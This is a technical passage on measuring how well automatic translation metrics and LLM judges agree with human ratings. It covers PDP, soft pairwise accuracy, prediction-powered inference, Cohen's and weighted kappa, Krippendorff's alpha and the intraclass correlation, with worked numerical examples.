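PDP is undefined only if either set of scores is tied on every pair in the whole dataset, and *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* sets it to 0 in that case. Both sentinels that don't take the translation as input therefore get 0 and share last place on English–German.

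The third sentinel scores a translation without access to the source or a reference, so it can detect clumsy language but not mistranslation. On English–German, it ranked sixth under tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy and 16th under PDP. It also ranked lower under PDP on Japanese–Chinese, 21st instead of 12th, but higher on English–Spanish, seventh instead of tenth. The paper describes the English–Spanish result as less reliable because many of the translations had perfect human scores and all the scorers' accuracies were between 0.680 and 0.689.

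The researchers also treated repeated human annotation as if it came from two more scorers. On the 2023 English–German data, they obtained these ranks among 34 scorers:

| Measure | Second round of annotation | Third round of annotation |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | 1st | 2nd |
| Pooled r | 4th | 1st |
| Calibrated pairwise accuracy | 5th | 8th |
| Average of r per segment | 9th | 15th |

The paper assumes that people rate better than any scorer, so a measure should rank them first. Pooled r does nearly as well as PDP on this test. But a single person's annotations are noisy, so a measure that ranks a good scorer above a human is not necessarily wrong.

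### How 39 errors can dominate PDP

PDP also inherits Pearson's sensitivity to extreme values. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* tests what PDP rewards by constructing artificial scorers from the human error marks. Each scorer reports the true penalties for one type of error and ignores the rest.

| Error type | Number of errors | Average penalty | Calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 | 0.526 | 0.038 |
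| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.35 | 0.646 | 0.600 |
| Not a translation at all | 39 | 25 | 0.431 | 0.459 |

PDP gives almost no credit for detecting punctuation errors, but pairwise accuracy gives a lot, because even a tiny penalty can decide which of two translations is better. Across error types, the credit PDP gives had a Spearman's ρ of 0.74 with the average penalty and 0.40 with the number of errors. For pairwise accuracy, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.66. The paper presents PDP's stronger correlation with the average penalty as an advantage, since annotators give larger penalties to errors they consider more serious.

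But the last row also shows a weakness of PDP. A scorer that detected only those 39 failures would be useless for choosing between two ordinary translations, yet its PDP would be 0.459, higher than the 0.443 of XCOMET, the best of the 26 scorers on the same data.

PDP and pooled r also degraded more than the other measures when the researchers changed a single score to an extreme value, but less when they added random noise to every score. The paper suggests clipping extreme scores. On a five-point scale, a few 1s can still dominate the result, so researchers can remove the lowest-rated answers and recompute PDP.

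### Soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems

Outliers have also affected WMT's ranking of scorers by system averages, for which the organizers used Pearson's r for years. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examines results in which leading scorers had correlations as high as 0.9 over all the translation systems, but some of the correlations were negative over only the four best. A few poor systems, which almost any scorer can recognize, had produced much of the high r.

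WMT then adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the scorer and people put in the same order. This measure treats a narrow human preference like a clear one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT has used since 2024. For each pair of systems, it compares two p-values:

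SPA = average of ( 1 − |p_h − p_m| )

Here p_h comes from the human scores and p_m from the scorer's. Each is close to 0 when the evidence strongly favors the first system, close to 1 when it strongly favors the second, and about 0.5 when the systems are indistinguishable. To compute each value, the researcher repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random within segments and counts how often the difference between their averages is at least as large as the observed difference.

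If the human p-value is 0.45 and the scorer's is 0.55, plain pairwise accuracy is 0 for this pair because the human and scorer ratings rank the two systems in opposite orders. Soft pairwise accuracy is 0.90 because neither set of ratings shows a clear difference between the systems. If the human p-value is 0.50 and the scorer's is 0.01, soft pairwise accuracy is only 0.51 because the scorer's ratings show a clear difference that the human ratings do not.

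Plain accuracy also produces many ties between scorers. On English–German in 2022, 21 scorers had only 11 different accuracies, while soft pairwise accuracy gave each a different value. Over six datasets, soft pairwise accuracy produced 31% more statistically significant differences between scorers on average. Its ranking of scorers also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the translation systems.

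But Pearson's r over system averages has even more discriminative power than soft pairwise accuracy. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found more significant differences with r on all six of their datasets, for example 355 against 306 on English–German. The argument for soft pairwise accuracy therefore depends more on its resistance to outlying systems than on its power. Gao, Sicilia and Shi also object that soft pairwise accuracy uses p-values, which do not measure the size of a difference. With more segments, p-values move toward 0 or 1 even if the systems stay the same, so soft pairwise accuracy depends partly on the size of the test set.

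### Combining a judge with a small human sample

A developer can combine human ratings with a judge's scores. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average human rating of a chatbot's answers. People rate a random sample of 200 answers, and the judge scores those 200 and 10,000 others. The human average is 3.80. The judge's average, on a scale of 0 to 100, is 72 on the sample and 70 on the other answers, which suggests that the sample's answers were slightly better than the rest. If the human rating rises by 0.03 for each point of the judge's score, the corrected estimate is 3.80 + 0.03 × (70 − 72) = 3.74.

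Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In general, the estimate is

human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased, even if the judge is too generous, because the judge's bias affects both of its averages equally and cancels out. The best λ depends on how useful the judge is. With many unrated answers, the judge's average on them is almost free of chance error, and the remaining variance is that of z − λx divided by the number of human ratings. The smallest variance comes from setting λ to the slope of the best straight line for predicting z from x. The line leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance of z unexplained, so

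variance of the estimate = (1 − r²) × Var z / number of human ratings

Without the judge, the variance would be Var z divided by the same number.

| r | Remaining variance | Width of the confidence interval | Human ratings needed to match 400 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | 204 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 76 |

The saving is smaller when few answers are unrated. With L rated and U unrated answers, the factor is 1 − r² × U/(L + U). For example, with 200 rated answers, 800 unrated answers and an r of 0.7, the factor is 0.61 instead of 0.51.

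For this use, several objections to Pearson's r no longer apply. Although r doesn't measure whether the judge gives the same ratings as people, the human sample corrects the level. It is also appropriate that r depends on the mix of ratings. If 80% of the answers have a 5, there is less variation for the judge's scores to explain, and the lower r correctly predicts a smaller saving. Researchers should not correct r for noise in the human ratings, since that noise is part of the variance they want to reduce. Spearman's ρ cannot replace r in the formula. A judge may order every answer correctly even though its scores have a curved relationship with the human ratings, and a straight-line correction would then save less than one would expect from ρ.

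### Measuring a scorer by the ratings it saves

Gao, Sicilia and Shi turned this formula into a measure of scorers in August 2026. To compare two translation systems, they estimated the average difference between the systems' human scores. For each pair of systems, r is the correlation between the human score differences and the scorer's score differences on the same segments. The prediction-powered saving ratio is the average of r² over all pairs, and it estimates the share of human annotation that the scorer could save if there are many unrated segments.

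The savings were modest. The table compares them with what a reader might expect from squaring the pooled r of the same scorer.

| Data | Best scorer | Pooled r | Pooled r² | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.57 | 32% | 15.5% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.50 | 25% | 13.5% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.59 | 34% | 9.3% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.64 | 40% | 18.6% |

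Pooled r overstates the saving because it includes differences in segment difficulty, which cancel out when both systems translate the same segments. Comparing systems on the same segments is still better, since using different segments increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

To check the ratio against actual savings, the researchers repeatedly sampled from the data and found how many human ratings each method needed to detect a difference 80% of the time. Across scorers, the saving ratio and the total number of ratings saved had a Pearson's r between 0.86 and 0.99. But because the ratio squares r, a scorer with a correlation of −0.6 would save as many ratings as one with 0.6, so the ratio does not measure agreement.

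The same experiments show why the human sample is necessary. When the researchers used only the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge, their nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The intervals were narrow because the judge had scored many segments, but its bias shifted them away from the true difference. When the researchers combined the judge's scores with human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

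The method needs more care with very small samples, because the researcher must estimate λ and the variances from the same few ratings. In simulations with 20 human ratings and two equally good systems, the standard test wrongly favored the first system in up to 12% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test that re-estimated λ after each permutation kept the error rate close to 5%.

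## Judges that rank well but give the wrong ratings

A small human sample can correct a judge's average, but developers often use individual scores directly, for example to block answers that score below 3 or to tell a student that an essay earned a 4. A judge that always rates one point below people has a Pearson's r and a Spearman's ρ of 1, even though it never gives the same rating as a person. A developer who used it to block answers that score below 3 would also block every answer that people rated 3. Agreement coefficients detect this kind of error.

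### Kappa, α and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares the share of answers with matching ratings, p_o, with the share expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

To find p_e, the researcher multiplies the human's share of each rating by the judge's share and adds up the products. κ is 1 if all the ratings match and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance. If the human gives a 5, κ treats a 4 from the judge as just as wrong as a 1.

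Weighted kappa instead gives each pair of ratings a weight that grows with the distance between them:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed weight) / (average weight expected by chance)

Linear weights are the differences between the ratings, and quadratic weights are the squares of those differences. For a judge's ratings x and human ratings z, the average squared difference is

Var x + Var z − 2 Cov(x, z) + (x̄ − z̄)²

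If the two sets of ratings were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the other terms would stay the same. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore

κ_q = 2 Cov(x, z) / ( Var x + Var z + (x̄ − z̄)² )

Krippendorff's α is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It calculates expected disagreement by randomly pairing ratings pooled from all raters, whereas kappa keeps each rater's own distribution of ratings. α works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between ratings. The α values below use squared differences.

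The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers, and not from differences between raters or from chance error. For n answers and k raters, the version that measures absolute agreement is

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / ( MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E) )

MS_I measures the variation between answers, MS_R the variation between the raters' averages, and MS_E the remaining variation. With one human and one judge, MS_I − MS_E is 2 Cov(x, z) and MS_I + MS_E is Var x + Var z. In a large sample, the formula's last term is the squared difference of the means, so this ICC equals κ_q. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out that term and would be 1 for the judge that rates a point too low. Researchers who report an ICC should therefore state which version they used.

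### The shifted judge on two rating mixes

The table shows these measures for the judge that rates one point too low, first when human ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common and then when they make up 5%, 5%, 10% and 80% of the total. The last column is for a judge that gives every answer a 5.

| Measure | Shifted judge, equal shares | Shifted judge, 80% rated 5 | Always 5, 80% rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
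| r and ρ | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Average absolute error | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Cohen's κ | −0.23 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Linear weighted κ | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| κ_q and ICC | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.67 | 0.43 | −0.09 |

Both variances and the covariance are 1.25 with equal shares, so κ_q = 2.5/(2.5 + 1) = 0.71. They are 0.6275 with the second mix, so κ_q = 1.255/(1.255 + 1) = 0.56. The judge makes the same error on every answer in both samples, but the error is larger relative to the spread of the ratings in the second. The shift lowers agreement coefficients, but they also depend on the rating mix, just as correlations do.

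The average error is the same in both samples, but it can favor a judge whose scores contain no information about quality. The judge that always gives a 5 has higher exact agreement and a lower average error than the shifted judge, although all its agreement coefficients are zero or slightly less.

### How κ_q differs from Pearson's r

If s_x and s_z are the standard deviations of the judge's and the human ratings, the formula for κ_q can also take this form:

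κ_q = r × 2 s_x s_z / ( s_x² + s_z² + (x̄ − z̄)² )

The factor after r is 1 if the two sets of ratings have the same mean and spread, and smaller otherwise. It is 0.96 if both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 0.3, and 0.80 if the means are equal but the judge's ratings have half the spread of the human ratings. So κ_q and r are close unless the judge's ratings are clearly shifted or compressed. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, for example, the correlations are 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference, and the ICCs are about 15% lower, at 0.51 and 0.12.

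Because κ_q penalizes a narrow spread, it can be higher for scores with larger errors. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a judge's scores correlate with them at 0.60. The average squared error is smallest, at 0.64, when the judge's scores have the same mean as the human ratings and a standard deviation of 0.60, but κ_q is then only 0.53. Stretching the scores to a standard deviation of 1 raises κ_q to 0.60 and the average squared error to 0.80. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) proves that, for linear prediction, the predictions with the highest κ_q are a stretched version of those with the smallest squared error, and that their κ_q equals the correlation. A developer who tunes a judge to maximize κ_q may therefore get less accurate scores.

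### Two local judges with similar correlations

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* shows how much a correlation can leave out. A small GPT-2 model wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two open-weight judges that run locally scored the same answers. Ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
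| Pearson's r | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Average absolute error | 27.7 (25.7 to 29.9) | 18.6 (17.0 to 20.5) |
| Judge's average minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The correlations are too close to separate the judges, but LLaMA's average error is nine points larger, and the intervals for the errors do not overlap. Both judges gave ratings that were too high, and LLaMA's were too high by much more.

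Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would correct its average but leave r at 0.275. Even the best straight-line conversion of its scores would leave 92% of the variance in the human ratings unexplained (88% for Qwen). Giving every answer the average human score would be almost as accurate. Developers can therefore use the average difference to estimate how much error a simple correction could remove, and the correlation to estimate how much would remain after recalibration. Averaging repeated scores would not help much either, since LLaMA gave the same score three times in a row for 97% of the answers.

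A judge can also have the right average and still make large errors. *BenGER* (2026) tests GPT-5.4-mini as a grader of solutions to German law problems. Its average score was 0.01 raw points below that of the human reviewers, and its r was 0.76. But its average absolute error was 10.8 raw points. The average scores were close because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Its κ was 0.60 on whether a solution passed or failed.

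### Which grading scale gives the best agreement

In their study of grading scales, Li and colleagues used the ICC because Pearson's r ignores shifts between raters. They conclude that people and models agree best on the 0 to 5 scale, where the ICC between the average student and average model scores was highest.

The evidence for that ranking is weak. With 150 items, a correlation of about 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, which is more than the lead of 0.013 over the 0 to 100 scale. The lead over the 0 to 10 scale is 0.048, but changing the temperature shifted some results by more than that. For example, Gemini's ICC on the 0 to 100 scale varied from 0.704 to 0.784 across four temperatures.

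The results for the six sources of 25 items each also show how the ICC depends on the data. The error is the average absolute difference as a share of the scale.

| Source of items | ICC, 0 to 5 | Error, 0 to 5 | Scale with the highest ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.102 | 0 to 100 |
| MoralChoice, moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.095 | 0 to 5 |
| ToxiGen, toxic language | 0.862 | 0.130 | 0 to 5 |
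| SummEval, summaries | 0.582 | 0.100 | 0 to 5 |
| TruthfulQA, factual answers | 0.565 | 0.157 | 0 to 5 |
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.085 | 0 to 10 |

MT-Bench has both the smallest error and the lowest ICC, which restriction of range would explain. If the differences between people and models are normally distributed, these figures imply that the scores on STS-B had nearly three times the spread of those on MT-Bench. But that may not be the whole explanation, because the models agreed with one another much less than the students did. On MT-Bench, the ICC for the average of the 12 students was still 0.90, while for the average of the six models it was only 0.63.

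### An exact match of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.48

Some researchers report only how often a judge gives the same label as a person. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. On MT-Bench, where people preferred answer A, preferred answer B or called a tie, nearly all the judges matched the human label 80% to 85% of the time. Judges near the top of that range had a κ of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to agreement by chance.

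Chance agreement explains only part of the gap. With the chance rate of one third that Norman and colleagues give, an exact match of 0.85 would correspond to a κ of 0.78. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because their exact match excludes pairs that people tied, while κ includes them. Suppose people tie 20% of the pairs and a judge never gives a tie. If the judge is right on 85% of the other pairs, it matches people on 68% of all pairs. With A and B equally common, chance agreement is 40%, so κ is (0.68 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.47. The low κ seems to reflect failure to predict ties, which matters less to a developer who must choose one answer.

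Correcting for chance is still worthwhile. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Qwen 3 8B had an exact match of 0.83 and a κ of 0.62. If the two labels are equally common, chance correction alone would turn an exact match of 0.83 into a κ of 0.66.

In extreme cases, κ can be zero despite frequent agreement. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports that two people who marked GPT-5's answers to open-ended mathematics questions agreed on 70% of them but had a κ of 0.00. The paper suggests that one mark was much more common than the other. κ is exactly zero whenever one rater gives every answer the same mark, which may have happened here. Such a result is weak evidence of the raters' skill, because they had few chances to show it.

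Weighted kappa can be high even when a judge often misses the exact rating. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the combined human label on a five-level scale in only 66.7% of cases, but its κ_q was 0.84, within the 0.74 to 0.90 range for pairs of experts. The paper treats κ_q as the better summary because exact agreement counts a miss by one level as heavily as a miss by four. That is reasonable for a benchmark average, but if a decision depends on the exact level, the judge would still be wrong a third of the time.

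### What a survey of 24 papers recommends

Rao and Callison-Burch classify 11 of the 24 papers in their survey mainly by their use of graded scores, and list weighted kappa for none of them. They also find that papers treat ties, invalid outputs and refusals in different ways and almost never present the treatment as a deliberate choice.

For ordinal scores such as 1 to 5, they advise researchers to "prefer weighted κ or another ordinal-aware agreement coefficient". They don't argue for this in detail, because their proofs concern binary labels, for which the usual correlations are identical. In their list, they also praise JUDGE-BENCH for matching its statistics to its data, although JUDGE-BENCH used Spearman's ρ for graded scores.

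Their case for κ is clearer on binary labels. κ is never larger in absolute value than the correlation, and the two are equal only if judge and human give the positive label equally often. In one of their examples, a judge labels 60 of 100 answers positive, people label 50 positive, and 70 of the labels match. κ is 0.400 and the correlation is 0.408. Even a ten-point difference in the percentage of positive labels barely separates the two coefficients, and it is easier to see by comparing the percentages directly.

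Their checklist has 11 items, which in short form are:

1. Name the type of judgment, such as binary or ordinal, before choosing a statistic.
2. On binary labels, report only one of the equivalent correlations.
3. Report accuracy together with a measure such as Cohen's κ.
4. Publish the table of counts, or at least precision and recall.
5. If all the labels on one side are the same, report the counts and mark the coefficient as unavailable.
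6. State how the analysis treats ties, invalid outputs and "cannot assess".
7. Report how often each of these occurs.
8. If the analysis excludes answers that the judge declined to assess, report the share that remains.
9. With three or more labels, publish the weights for each kind of disagreement.
10. State the level at which the analysis combines results.
11. For a panel of judges, report one measure of agreement among them and a table of counts for each judge.

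The sixth item can change the result noticeably. Rao and Callison-Burch analyze one table of 100 judgments in which both sides sometimes answer "cannot assess". κ is 0.42 if they exclude those answers, 0.39 if they count them as negative and 0.37 if they keep them as a third label.

The tenth item matters when a judge applies several criteria. In another of their examples, κ is 0.9 on an easy criterion that most answers meet and 0.2 on a hard one that few answers meet. The two values average 0.55, but κ computed on all the decisions pooled together is about 0.85, which hides the judge's weakness on the hard criterion.

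For ordinal ratings, the fourth item is the most useful. A five-by-five table shows the rating mix, the direction of any shift and the number of large errors. Readers can also use it to calculate any pooled coefficient, with whatever weights they prefer. But the table doesn't show which answers belong to the same prompt, so researchers must report within-prompt results separately.

### The choice of weights

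Critics of weighted kappa object that the weights are arbitrary. On a five-point scale, a one-point error has a quarter of the weight of a four-point error under linear weights and a sixteenth under quadratic weights. For the shifted judge with equal shares, switching from linear to quadratic weights raises κ from 0.33 to 0.71. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter* reports that quadratic weights gave the higher value in 19 of 20 published tables of ratings. It warns that researchers may choose lenient weights to make agreement look better.

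Researchers can also set the weights by hand. An Italian research assessment gave partial credit when two ratings of an article differed. According to *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018), the credit was 0.5 if the ratings were in the first and third categories but 0.2 if they were in the second and fourth, although both pairs are two categories apart. Unequal weights may be justified if some errors are more serious than others, but kappas with different weights are not comparable.

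The two standard weightings for kappa, quadratic and linear, both have a theoretical basis. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) points out that quadratic weights connect kappa to the ICC. Linear weights make kappa a weighted average of the kappas from splitting the scale into low and high ratings at each possible point. The paper adds that either weighting can behave badly on some data.

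*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* proves that, on a scale with an odd number of ratings, κ_q can be unaffected by how often both raters give the middle one. This happens if one rater uses the ratings symmetrically, which on a five-point scale means as many 1s as 5s and as many 2s as 4s. Suppose a person rates ten answers 2 and ten answers 4, and a judge gives the same ratings except that it rates two of the 2s as 4 and two of the 4s as 2. Exact agreement is 80% and κ_q is 0.60. Adding 80 answers that both rate 3 raises exact agreement to 96% and Cohen's κ from 0.60 to 0.88, but κ_q stays at 0.60. Pearson's r also stays at 0.60, so κ_q shares this property with the correlation it is meant to improve on.

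κ_q also does not show the direction of a shift. A judge that rates one point too high gets the same value as one that rates one point too low, if their scores are otherwise equally accurate. Researchers should therefore report the difference between the averages as well.

### Scores on different scales

Agreement coefficients require the judge's and the human's ratings to be on the same scale, so the result can depend on how the researcher converts the scores. The earlier judge scored ten answers from 0 to 100 and ordered them all correctly. If the researcher converts its scores linearly, with 0 becoming 1 and 100 becoming 5, and then rounds them, two of the ten match the human ratings and κ_q is 0.44. With the earlier cut points of 30 and 50, κ_q is 1.

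This difference arises mainly because the judge scores good answers from 60 upward, so the straight-line conversion places many of them too low. Rounding causes little of it. The formula for κ_q also works on unrounded scores, for which the straight-line conversion gives 0.47. A researcher can choose better cut points using one set of human ratings and then calculate κ_q on another. The result measures the judge and the conversion together, which is appropriate if the developer will use both.

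### When only the order matters

A constant shift is harmless if the developer uses only the order of the scores, for example to select the best of four answers or to rank models. The shift still lowers κ_q, which can therefore give a higher score to a judge that orders answers less accurately. If ratings 2 to 5 are equally common, a judge with the right mean and spread but an r of only 0.75 would get a κ_q of 0.75, while the shifted judge, which orders everything perfectly, would get 0.71.

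But a shift that differs between groups of answers can change the order. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, compares the average score of three LLM judges with that of three people on a five-point scale. The judges scored 0.29 and 0.35 points lower than people on two groups of languages with more training data, but the two averages matched on languages with little training data. If people rated a model equally good in two languages, the judges could therefore score it about 0.3 points higher in the language with less data.
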